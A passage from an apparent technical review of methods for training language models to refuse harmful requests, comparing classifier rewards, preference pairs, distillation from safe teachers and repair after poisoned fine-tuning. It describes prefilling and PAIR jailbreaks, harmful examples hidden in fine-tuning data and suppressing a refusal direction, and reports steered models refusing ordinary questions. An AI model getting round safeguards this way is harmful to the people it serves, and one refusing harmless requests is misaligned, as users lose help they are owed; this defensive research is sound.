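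The choice of classifier also matters. When WildGuard's probabilities were used as the reward, HarmBench attack success fell to 4.0% and 6.3% in the two runs, but both runs ended with a worse StrongReject score than the original model's. A second grader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, flagged additional harmful answers that WildGuard had rated safe with high confidence. Most of these answers opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content.

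Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a larger judge, GPT-4o-mini, brought no clear safety benefit. GPT-4o-mini flagged 58.1% of the harmless answers among those cases, and Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 49.7% and 39.3%. Training also became erratic in some runs with this judge. When GPT-4o-mini scored every answer to a harmful prompt, attack success in one Llama run was 73.0% after 100 steps and 1.7% after 200, so testing only one checkpoint could have been badly misleading.

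### Turning verdicts into preference pairs

A developer can also use a classifier's scores without reinforcement learning, through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The classifier only has to score the answers once, when the developer builds the pairs. *InvThink* points out the disadvantage that DPO learns from pairs, whereas GRPO can compare a whole group of answers.

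Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, used this approach in a method called Self-MOA. They worked with four small models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. Then they repeated the following loop for 15 rounds:

1. Generate up to 1,000 new attack prompts, using models trained on attacks that have already worked.
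2. Have the target model write several answers to each prompt.
3. Score every answer for safety with Llama Guard 3 and for helpfulness with UltraLM-13B.
4. Pair the most helpful answers with the least helpful ones, mark the more helpful answer in each pair as chosen, and store both safety scores.
5. Once there are about 1,000 pairs, train the target model on them.

It may seem odd to choose the more helpful answer in a method meant to improve safety. The safety scores enter through the loss:

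$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta - m_0 - 0.99\,(s_c - s_r)\,]\big)$$

Here *σ* is the logistic function, $m_\theta$ is the target model's log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $m_0$ is the same difference for a frozen copy of the model from before the update. The safety scores of the two answers are $s_c$ and $s_r$, and *β* is a constant. If the chosen answer is the safer one, the loss is larger and training moves the model more strongly towards that answer.

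Even when the more helpful answer in a pair is dangerous, training still makes it more likely, because the safety scores only weaken the push toward it. With safety scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and *β* at 1, the initial push is 2.2 times as strong when the helpful answer is the safe one as when it is the dangerous one. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, it is only 1.08 times as strong. Some of Self-MOA's safety improvement may therefore have come from UltraLM's helpfulness scores, if they tended to be higher for safe answers.

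On six sets of harmful prompts, Self-MOA improved the average safety score by 41.2% over the models without safety training, and helpfulness fell by 9.4%. On SALAD-Bench, a much larger safety benchmark, safety improved by 35.0% and helpfulness barely changed. Separate models graded the responses, so these scores don't rely on the classifiers used in training.

Saha and colleagues also trained the same models on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs from PKU-RLHF. Self-MOA used between a sixth and an eleventh as much data. On the harmful prompts, it scored 17.1% better on safety but 6.75% lower on helpfulness. On harmless prompts, the two methods were almost equally helpful.

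Self-MOA's advantage looks smaller in human ratings. Its average safety rating was 3.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 for training on the human-labelled pairs, but each method scored higher on two of the four models. Each rating came from a single person, and only 30 prompts were used per model. Most of the average difference came from Gemma-2-2B, where Self-MOA scored 3.20 and the human-labelled pairs 2.13. On the other three models, the averages were 3.60 and 3.61 respectively, so the classifiers' pairs did about as well as the human ones with far less data.

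## Training on a safe model's next-token probabilities

A safe teacher's next-token probabilities can show the student where an answer starts to go wrong and which words would have been better there, unlike a classifier's verdict on the whole answer. The results depend on which model is the teacher and on whether the teacher or the student writes the text.

### The two procedures

In off-policy distillation, the teacher answers each request and the student reads that answer. At each position *l*, the loss compares the student's next-token distribution $p_l$ with the teacher's, $q_l$:

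$$L_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{teacher}} \sum_{l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_l \parallel p_l)$$

The developer can generate the teacher's answers once and reuse them. Many developers keep only the text and fine-tune the student on it. Averaged over many answers, this fine-tuning loss equals the off-policy loss plus a constant (the teacher's entropy), so the student learns the same thing from a noisier signal. A closed model can therefore be an off-policy teacher even if the developer can't see its probabilities.

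In on-policy distillation, the current student writes the answer, and the frozen teacher gives its distribution at every position of the student's text. The usual loss reverses the order of the two distributions as well as changing the source of the text:

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{student}} \sum_{l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \parallel q_l)$$

Suppose the student tends to open its answers to harmful requests with "Sure, here are the steps". A safe teacher almost never writes this, so off-policy training, which uses the teacher's answers, gives the student almost no practice at recovering from it. On-policy training uses the student's own answers, and after this opening the teacher may give high probability to a word such as "However", which would turn the answer away from complying. But the student has to write new answers throughout training, which takes a lot of compute when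 each answer includes thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### What each direction of the divergence punishes

In the opening section's example, the teacher gives 0.9 to refusing and 0.1 to complying, and the student gives 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the two divergences are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher} \parallel \text{student}) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} = 1.354 - 0.208 \approx 1.15$$

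$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \parallel \text{teacher}) = 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} = -0.301 + 1.664 \approx 1.36$$

The large term in the forward divergence comes from the student refusing too rarely, and the large term in the reverse divergence comes from it complying too often. These are the same error when the student can only refuse or comply, and either loss reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher.

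With three options, forward and reverse KL can give different measures of how far a student is from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives 0.45 to "Sorry", 0.45 to "I" (as in "I can't") and 0.1 to "Sure". A student that gives them 0.88, 0.02 and 0.1 complies exactly as often as the teacher but nearly always starts its refusals with "Sorry". Its forward divergence is 1.10 and its reverse divergence is 0.53. Forward KL pushes the student harder to learn the missing wording, which doesn't make it safer. *PolicyAlign* recommends reverse KL because of cases like this.

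Reverse KL has a weakness, though, on requests that the student is almost certain to answer. Let $p$ and $q$ be the student's and the teacher's probabilities of refusing, and let $g = \ln(p/(1-p))$ be the student's score for refusing. The gradients with respect to $g$ are

$$\text{forward: } p - q \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

In the example these are −0.70 and −0.57, so both losses push towards refusal with similar strength. If the student refuses only 1% of the time, the values are −0.89 and −0.07. Reverse KL then pushes about one-thirteenth as strongly as forward KL, on the kind of request where the student most needs correcting.

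### A small teacher made safe in pretraining

Shang and colleagues tested whether SafeLM-1.7B can teach its "native safety", meaning the safety it acquired in pretraining, to three models that had ordinary pretraining. The smallest is SmolLM2-1.7B, SafeLM-1.7B's ordinary counterpart, which has the same vocabulary. The other two are Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The prompts come from SafeLM's safety pretraining data. For each prompt, the student generates two continuations of up to 256 tokens, and the loss is the reverse KL over the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. This loss has a weight of 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 goes to fine-tuning on general and safety instructions, because the teacher is only a text predictor and can't teach the student to chat. The comparison model gets ordinary safety training, which uses the same instructions but no teacher.

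Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned every finished model for one epoch on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. This tests how well the refusals survive harmless training. The table gives the average attack success rate over four sets of harmful requests and the average accuracy over four tests of general ability.

| Model | ASR before GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
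| Student, ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| Student, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| Student, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
| Student, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| SafeLM after ordinary safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |

All the students look safe before the mathematics training, so tests at that stage give little reason to prefer one method. Afterwards, the student trained on-policy from SafeLM gives about a third as many harmful answers as the others. Neither off-policy training on SafeLM's answers nor on-policy training with an ordinary teacher has any lasting benefit over ordinary safety training.

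Shang and colleagues attribute the difference between on-policy and off-policy training to the source of the text. At positions where the original SmolLM2 would write particular harmful words, the on-policy student gave those words far less probability than the off-policy student did. But the off-policy run used forward KL and the on-policy run used reverse KL, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the text's source from the effect of the KL direction. A run with forward KL on the student's own text would help separate them. The averages also come from a single training run per method, although the on-policy student did best of the four students on every benchmark.

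The result is more surprising because SafeLM was barely better than guessing on multiple-choice tests, scoring 26.6% with four options per question and 21.1% with five. The student kept its own, much higher accuracy, which suggests that a teacher needs little general knowledge to train a student to refuse plainly harmful requests. This may not hold for harmful technical requests that look innocent, since these benchmarks contain few of them.

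The instruction data mattered for safety as well as ability. When Shang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter student without it, average accuracy fell from 51.1% to 47.4%, and the later mathematics training raised the attack success rate by 13.5 points instead of 9.9.

In one example, the opening of the student's response changed before the rest did. After 250 updates, the student answered a request for tools that collect email addresses from websites by apologising and then describing some popular ones. After 500 updates, it refused without recommending any.

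The approach also worked when the student could process images. After further training on science questions, a vision-language model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 33.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 8.8% for one trained on-policy from the text-only SafeLM. In another experiment, the teacher's developers had removed dangerous biology from its pretraining data. A 7-billion-parameter student trained from this teacher regained almost none of that knowledge during GSM8K training, while a student that had unlearned the same material by a standard method regained a good deal. However, the distilled student was less capable in general, with an average accuracy of 51.4% against 56.9%.

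### Teachers and students with different vocabularies

SafeLM and the Llama students split text into different tokens. SafeLM's vocabulary has "ammonium" as one token, while Llama splits it into "ammon" and "ium". From that word on, tokens at the same position in the teacher's and student's sequences no longer cover the same text. The two models' next-token distributions also range over different vocabularies.

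To compare them, Shang and colleagues used General On-policy Logit Distillation (GOLD), which has three parts:

1. GOLD divides both token sequences into groups that cover the same stretch of text. "Ammonium" forms one group, with one teacher token and two student tokens.
2. It multiplies the probabilities within a group. If the student gives "ammon" 0.5 and then "ium" 0.9, its probability for the whole word is 0.45, which is comparable with the teacher's probability for "ammonium".
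3. It compares tokens that are spelled identically in both vocabularies one to one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. For the tokens left over, it uses a cruder measure called the Universal Logit Distillation (ULD) distance.

ULD sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and adds up the absolute differences, regardless of which tokens the probabilities belong to. This is a serious flaw for safety training. In the two-option example, the sorted probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for the teacher and 0.8 and 0.2 for the student, so the distance is 0.2. The student can reduce it to zero by raising its probability of complying from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the teacher's 0.9 is for refusing.

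The results fit this. After GSM8K training, the 3-billion-parameter student had an ASR of 11.57% with GOLD, 18.74% with ordinary safety training, and 23.58% with ULD alone. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the ASR was 11.86% with GOLD and 16.66% with ordinary safety training. ULD alone also pairs tokens by position, so it compares mismatched text as soon as the two models split a word differently.

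Distillation is clearly less beneficial across model families than within one. It closed about 67% of the gap between ordinary safety training and SafeLM for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, 40% for the 3-billion one and 30% for the 8-billion one. On one of the four benchmarks, the largest student did slightly worse than its ordinarily trained counterpart. The Llama students differ from the teacher in vocabulary, architecture and size, so it's unclear which difference weakens the transfer.

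The method's safety benefit disappears fairly quickly when harmful examples are deliberately added to the training data. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the GSM8K data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the 1.7-billion-parameter models on 500 harmful questions of the same kind. With no harmful data, the distilled student gave harmful answers to 21.4% of the questions and the ordinary student to 38.4%. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% onwards the two students were about equally unsafe. At 20%, the rate for SafeLM, the teacher, was still 23.2%, so the student had learned only part of the teacher's resistance to harmful data.

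### The model as its own teacher

Few safety-pretrained models exist, and a developer can often get a safe teacher by giving the target model strict instructions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, call their version of this OPSA. (The safety tax is the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training.) The student answers without special instructions. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that reads the same answer with an instruction *c* placed before the request:

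$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<l}) \parallel p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<l})\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the frozen original model, $p_\theta$ is the student and $y_{<l}$ is the answer before position *l*. On harmful requests, the instruction *c* tells the teacher to refuse briefly, without offering an educational version or partial help. On harmless requests, a different instruction tells it to help without adding disclaimers. The developer therefore has to know in advance which requests are harmful, and each harmless request mislabelled as harmful directly trains the student to over-refuse.

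**Choosing the instruction.** An instruction that barely changes the teacher's behaviour gives the student nothing to learn. Fu and colleagues measure its strength with the teacher flip rate (TFR):

$$\mathrm{TFR}(c) = \frac{\text{harmful requests answered unsafely without } c \text{ but safely with } c}{\text{all harmful requests}}$$

If a model answers 140 of 200 harmful requests unsafely, and the instruction makes 100 of those answers safe, the TFR is 50%. The TFR can't exceed 70% for this model because the other 60 answers were already safe. Even a good instruction can therefore have a low TFR on a fairly safe model, so the measure is best for comparing instructions on the same model.

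Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidate instructions and trained three models with each of three candidates. A one-sentence instruction to refuse silently flipped 9% to 19% of requests, depending on the model, and the strictest one flipped 54% to 78%. For every model, the higher an instruction's flip rate, the fewer harmful answers the model gave after training. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only three instructions and they ranked in the same order on every model.

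They also state that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate, but their detailed figures show that it did. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts after training with the weakest instruction and 23.5% after training with the strongest. TFR counts only harmful requests, so the developer can't use it to detect this problem, but could detect it by measuring how often the finished student refuses harmless requests.

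**Comparison with other teachers.** Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with two off-policy methods on prompts from the same collection. SafeChain fine-tunes the student on answers from an external teacher, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. ThinkSafe (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) has the original student write answers under an instruction to refuse, keeps those that Llama Guard labels safe, and fine-tunes the student on them. Each cell in the table gives the average share of harmful answers on three benchmarks, then the average share of harmless prompts refused on two benchmarks.

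| Model | Original, harmful answers only | SafeChain (external teacher) | ThinkSafe (own answers) | OPSA (own probabilities) | OPSA's gain over ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 46.7%, 2.5% | 19.0%, 14.8% | 15.4%, 6.4% | 5.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 40.5%, 1.3% | 13.8%, 4.6% | 3.9%, 11.9% | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 34.0%, 0.8% | 1.1%, 8.1% | 1.9%, 6.2% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 73.3% | 51.1%, 2.6% | 42.0%, 13.9% | 32.3%, 6.3% | 8.85 |
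| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 54.8% | 34.4%, 1.1% | 10.0%, 8.0% | 8.8%, 4.1% | 2.32 |

The last column is in points on a 100-point score that averages all five benchmarks. OPSA gained most on the small models, probably because ThinkSafe had left them more room to improve, while Qwen3-8B had already reached 96.1 with ThinkSafe. The gains did not always include less over-refusal, which OPSA halved on the smallest model but more than doubled on Qwen3-1.7B.

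OPSA's average reasoning score was 3 points higher than ThinkSafe's, and more than half of that gap came from a single coding test. OPSA lowered Qwen3-0.6B's original score by 3.7 points, and no other model lost more than 1.3. Safety barely improved when Chen and colleagues copied token probabilities from a model's reasoning-off mode, but OPSA shows that a model can learn a lot from its own probabilities under a different set-up.

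Training on the external teacher's answers gave the worst safety results for all five models, and it left Qwen3-8B less safe than before training. This is a poor test of external teachers in general because the DeepSeek model is a strong reasoner rather than a safety specialist, and it apparently generated its answers without an instruction to refuse. SafeChain also doesn't use token probabilities or text from the student.

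OPSA's clearest advantage is against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reasoning so that it begins by complying. On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the success rate was 14.3% with ThinkSafe and 3.6% with OPSA, and no attempt succeeded on the two larger Qwen models. This is roughly what one would expect, because the student has practised on its own compliant openings. PAIR, which keeps rewriting the request, succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on three of the five models. When Fu and colleagues tried each harmful request on Qwen3-8B 339 times with hand-written jailbreaks, at least one attempt still worked for 61.6% of the requests with OPSA, compared with 90.6% with ThinkSafe.

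The main OPSA runs average forward and reverse KL, but Fu and colleagues also tried each direction alone on Qwen3-0.6B. Forward KL gave the fewest harmful answers (11.8%, against 13.6% for reverse KL and 15.4% for the average) but the most over-refusal (10.3%, against 8.5% and 6.4%). This gives little support to the argument that reverse KL is better at suppressing unsafe answers. However, chance may explain much of the pattern, because the averaged loss should give results between the other two, and it falls outside their range on both measures. The overall scores differ by only 0.6 points.

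When the teacher is an instructed copy of the student, it is strongly influenced by what the student has already written. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having an untrained student begin an answer to a harmful request and the instructed teacher finish it. The share of answers that ended up safe, called the teacher rescue rate, dropped steeply as the student's part grew longer. Deep into a harmful answer, the teacher's probabilities mostly favour continuing it. On-policy training therefore gives the student practice at recovering only from openings that the teacher can recover from too. The rescue rate rises during training because the student's openings become safer.

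### Why the model's own answers disturb it less

ThinkSafe comes with a mathematical argument for using the student as its own source of data. Let $p_0$ be the original student, and let α be the probability that its answer to some request passes the safety filter. Let $p_0^+$ be its distribution over only the answers that pass. For any distribution *r* over acceptable answers, Lee and colleagues show that

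$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \parallel p_0) = -\ln \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \parallel p_0^+)$$

If the student answers acceptably 20% of the time, the first term is 1.61 whatever training data is used. The second term is zero only if the training answers are the student's own acceptable answers in their original proportions. An external teacher with a different style increases the second term on every request, including harmless ones. A teacher of the same size as the student can increase it as much as a large one.

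The instruction to refuse also shifts those proportions, so ThinkSafe isn't free of this extra divergence. Let λ be the share of harmful requests, $G_b$ and $G_h$ the teacher's average extra divergence on harmless and harmful requests, and *H* the extra divergence that the instruction causes on harmful ones. The student's own answers stay closer to the original model when

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,G_h > \lambda H$$

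This should usually hold if most requests are harmless, because the student generates ThinkSafe's answers to them without any instruction. However, this argument is about preserving abilities. Staying close to the original model doesn't make a student safe, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that divergence alone doesn't determine how well a model performs.

Lee and colleagues' tests also leave some doubt about how much on-policy training adds. On Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe came close to on-policy self-distillation in both safety and reasoning while taking much less time, whereas Fu and colleagues found a gap of 5.49 points on the same model. Lee and colleagues trained a small LoRA correction, while Fu and colleagues updated every weight and chose their teacher's instruction by flip rate. The training method alone can make a large difference. ThinkSafe's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench was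 40.4% in the original tests and 7.6% when Fu and colleagues reproduced it.

### Answers that an aligned model writes

An off-policy teacher's wording may also affect how long the safety lasts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. They paired the harmful instructions with one of three kinds of answer: fixed refusals from a short list, answers from a safety-trained chat model in the same family, or explanations of why the request was harmful (a method called NEST). They then fine-tuned every model on 10,000 more harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after this second round of fine-tuning.

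| Base model | Fixed refusals | Chat model's own answers | NEST explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

(Mistral's chat model had no explicit safety training, so its column is a weaker test of an aligned teacher.)

Training on the chat model's answers had a more lasting effect than training on fixed refusals in all three cases, and the models trained on explanations ended up safest. But by the end, every model gave harmful answers to most requests. NEST's lead is also largely due to a lower rate of harmful answers at the start. On Qwen and Mistral, that rate rose by more percentage points after NEST than after training on the chat model's answers.

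Zhang and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is an outlier because the base model would rarely write it and it has little to do with the particular request. In their account, the model can memorise it quickly and lose it just as quickly. In one check on Llama-3-8B, a fixed refusal produced a gradient of size 58.6 in the output layer, compared with 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence and 7.3 for an explanation suited to the request. Answers with a higher probability under the original model tended to last longer, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each setting, but only 0.28 when all the settings were pooled. Explanations are also longer and more varied than refusals, and the experiments don't separate the effects of probability, length and variety.

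When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama's chat model to analyse the harm, 94% of its answers still opened with a stock refusal. They cut this to 0.2% by weakening the model's safety training with 100 harmful examples and a change to its hidden states that suppresses refusal. However, a teacher with weakened safeguards may include harmful details in its explanations. NEST's trained model gave fairly specific harmful information slightly less often than the others (20.8% of requests, against 21.9% for the chat model's answers), but very specific information more often (5.2% against 3.3%). A developer who copies this approach should run every explanation through a safety classifier before training on it.

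The advantage of explanations held after more than one kind of later training. After training on GSM8K, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B refused fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals.

### When an external teacher is worth having

If the target model becomes safe under strict instructions, a copy of it given those instructions is a better first choice of reference model than a different model. The copy shares the target's vocabulary, can follow thousands of tokens of reasoning in the target's own style, and doesn't introduce another model's weaknesses. SafeLM, by contrast, supervised answers of at most 256 tokens and trained no reasoning models. ThinkSafe's fixed answers may be enough when compute is scarce, particularly for a large model that already refuses most harmful requests.

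An external teacher makes more sense when instructions fail. The strictest instruction flipped only 54% of requests on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and after OPSA that model still gave harmful answers to about a third of harmful requests. More training from the same teacher seems unlikely to fix that. The external teacher should be a safety specialist with open weights, ideally from the student's own model family. A larger general-purpose model is a worse choice, judging by SafeChain.

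The other reason to use an outside teacher is that someone will fine-tune the model later. SafeLM's on-policy student kept much more of its safety through harmless fine-tuning than the alternatives did, though this result rests on a single teacher and doesn't extend to people who deliberately add a lot of harmful data. A student taught by an instructed copy of itself may not stay as safe. The copy's safety comes from ordinary safety training, and on-policy distillation from an ordinary safety-trained teacher left Shang and colleagues' student at 15.82% after GSM8K. However, that teacher wasn't an instructed copy, and Fu and colleagues didn't fine-tune their students on a new task after OPSA. Training one student from SafeLM and another from its own instructed copy, then fine-tuning both on GSM8K, would test this directly.

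## Limiting where the safe teacher's signal applies

A safe teacher can handle harmful requests well but be much worse than the student at other tasks. Meta's Llama-2-7B chat model refuses most harmful requests, but it got no answers exactly right on a database-query test where a fine-tuned copy got about 60%. If that copy were trained to match the original model's next-token probabilities on every prompt, it would become safer and would also lose its ability to write queries. SafeLM's students avoided much of this loss because they also trained on ordinary instructions. A developer can also apply the teacher's signal only to certain examples or tokens, or vary its weight on each example.

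### Choosing a teacher for each example

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, try to repair a model after an attacker has made it unsafe. The attacker offers training data for a useful skill, such as turning questions into SQL database queries, and hides harmful questions and answers in it. A company that fine-tunes on this data gets a model that has the skill but also answers dangerous requests.

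Their method, Routing-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD), starts the student as a copy of the damaged model and gives it two frozen teachers. The original model from before the attack supervises harmful prompts, and the damaged model supervises task prompts. (Routing here means choosing a teacher, whereas gradient routing chooses which weights to change.) If $s(x)$ is the source label of example *x*, the student's target at position *t* is

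$$q_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{task}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } s(x) = \text{task} \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } s(x) = \text{harm} \end{cases}$$

The loss compares the student's distribution $p_t$ with this target on the *K* tokens that the teacher thinks likeliest, and lumps all the others together:

$$\ell_t = r_q\,\big[\ln r_q - \ln r_p\big] + \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } K} q_t(v)\,\big[\ln q_t(v) - \ln p_t(v)\big]$$

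Here $r_q$ and $r_p$ are the total probabilities that the teacher and the student give to tokens outside the top *K*. Suppose *K* is 2 and the safe teacher gives 0.6 to "Sorry", 0.35 to "I" and 0.05 to everything else, while the student gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The loss is then −0.14 + 1.08 + 0.44, or about 1.37. Without the first term, which compares $r_q$ and $r_p$, the loss would be lowest when the student put all its probability on the listed tokens, which is more than the teacher gives them.

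Despite the method's name, its training is off-policy in the usual sense, because the student is trained on stored examples and never generates text during training.

To test the repair, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on SQL data mixed with 1,500 harmful examples, then tested it on 700 other harmful prompts. They wrapped the attack data in the model's native chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a user's message. The company may not know which template the attacker used, so the researchers repaired the model once with the native template and once with a minimal "raw" one. The table gives results for test prompts in the same template as the repair. SSRD is an older method that corrects hidden states, and RESTA adds a precomputed correction to the weights.

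| Model | SQL correct, native | ASR, native | SQL correct, raw | ASR, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 18.6% |
| Damaged, not repaired | 61.1% | 62.1% | – | – |
| ROPD | 62.6% | 2.4% | 56.6% | 28.3% |
| SSRD | 58.2% | 3.1% | 48.1% | 46.3% |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 53.1% |

With the matching template, ROPD is only slightly better than SSRD. Its advantage is much larger with the wrong template, although the repaired model still gives harmful answers to 28.3% of the prompts. Part of this comes from the teacher, the original model, which gives harmful answers to 18.6% of them in the raw template. Guo and colleagues' figures suggest that the original model's refusals depend on the template, although they describe them as largely independent of it. The original version of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, gave harmful answers to 2.4% of prompts in its native template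 and 49.9% in a custom template designed for the attack.

The mismatch looks worse when the test uses the attacker's template. A model repaired with raw prompts and tested with native ones had an ASR of 35.6%. Increasing the repair data from 512 examples to 6,500 only lowered it from 41.6% to 26.0%. A developer should therefore repair in the native template and test in several. (Even the matched results aren't very stable. The ASR was 2.4% with 250 harmful examples, 9.3% with 750 and 1.8% with 1,500.)

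Removing the task teacher and its data lowered SQL accuracy from 60.7% to 56.3% in a run where both the attack and the repair used raw prompts. The model kept most of its SQL skill even though the only remaining teacher couldn't do the task, probably because that teacher supervised only harmful prompts. A run in which the original model supervised both kinds of prompt would show how much accuracy routing preserves, but the ablation doesn't include one.

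ROPD also relies on correct source labels. If a harmful example is labelled "task", the damaged model becomes the teacher for it. The student starts as a copy of that model, so the loss on this example begins at zero and rises if the student learns to refuse. Training would then preserve the behaviour it was meant to remove. Such mislabelling could easily happen, because the attacker hid the harmful examples in the task data, and a company that reused that data for the repair would label all of it "task". A safety classifier could sort the examples first, but any harmful ones it missed would still go to the wrong teacher.

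### Penalising only certain words

Even on a correctly labelled harmful prompt, a teacher differs from the student in many ways unrelated to safety, such as wording and formatting. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) try to transfer only the differences that concern safety, which is necessary because their teacher refuses almost everything.

The safe teacher is based on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a chat model's hidden states largely controls refusal. The direction is found by comparing the hidden states for 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts, then added to every token's hidden state at one layer of a copy of the model. Across seven safety benchmarks, the steered copies of four models had average attack success rates of 0.07% or less, compared with 0.69% to 4.46% for the same models with a safety instruction.

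The steered models also refused nearly all of 805 ordinary instructions. When someone asked who Larry Page is, steered Llama-3.2-3B declined to answer and brought up hacking and fraud. Steered Qwen2.5-7B called cleaning a showerhead unsafe.

SafeSteer selects its tokens and trains the student as follows:

1. The steered teacher writes eight short refusals to each of the 160 harmless prompts, five tokens long for Llama models and seven for Qwen.
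2. At each position, the program calculates how much the steering raised the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. The 200 tokens with the largest increases get one vote each.
3. The 50 tokens with the most votes become the safety tokens.
4. The student writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts, and the loss compares it with the teacher on those 50 tokens only.

Voting keeps a few extreme increases from dominating the list. The length of the refusals also affects which words are listed. If the program checks only the first token, it finds openings such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", while longer refusals add words such as "illegal" and "harmful".

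The selection can go badly wrong. When Li and colleagues let the unsteered Llama-3-8B write the text in step 1, the list filled up with line breaks. The student learned to insert empty paragraphs, and its ASR on the JailbreakBench benchmark rose from 1% to 75%. A developer should read the list before training, since reading 50 tokens takes a minute.

The loss is reverse KL with most of the vocabulary left out:

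$$L_t = \sum_{v \in S} p_s(v)\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Here $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and *S* is the list of safety tokens. Because the sum covers only part of the vocabulary, it isn't a true divergence. The derivative of $p_s\ln(p_s/p_t)$ with respect to $p_s$ is $\ln(p_s/p_t)+1$, which is zero at $p_s = p_t/e$, or about 37% of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives "Sorry" 0.9, the loss as written is lowest when the student gives it 0.33. So the loss moves a student that rarely refuses toward the teacher's probability but stops well short of it.

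Li and colleagues also tried rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to 1, which gives a proper divergence. Three of the four models became safer, but all four became less capable, by up to 4.8 points. The rescaled loss doesn't depend on the 50 tokens' total probability, and the researchers think training inflated that total at the expense of other tokens.

The table shows SafeSteer's results. Ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and coding. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it samples from its full distribution.

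| Model | ASR, temperature 0 | Ability, temperature 0 | Ability, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% → 0.91% | 71.68 → 71.39 | 71.31 → 71.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% → 1.48% | 68.90 → 69.17 | 68.53 → 67.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% → 4.06% | 63.61 → 62.86 | 60.08 → 55.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% → 3.54% | 63.64 → 63.18 | 60.21 → 60.05 |

This is a lot to get from 100 prompts, which make only 25 updates in batches of four. But the models were fairly safe to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show whether SafeSteer could make an unsafe model safe. Llama-3-8B barely changed. Llama-3.2-3B lost a good deal of ability at temperature 1, where its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 35.4% to 23.8%.

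Penalising the whole vocabulary instead of the 50 tokens lowered the average mathematics and coding score by 0.4 to 3.9 points at temperature 0. Restricting the loss therefore helps preserve ability, but the comparison didn't cover safety. The student also didn't inherit the teacher's habit of refusing ordinary requests. The token list may partly explain this, but every training prompt was harmful, so the teacher never supervised an answer to a harmless one.

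### Penalising only certain positions

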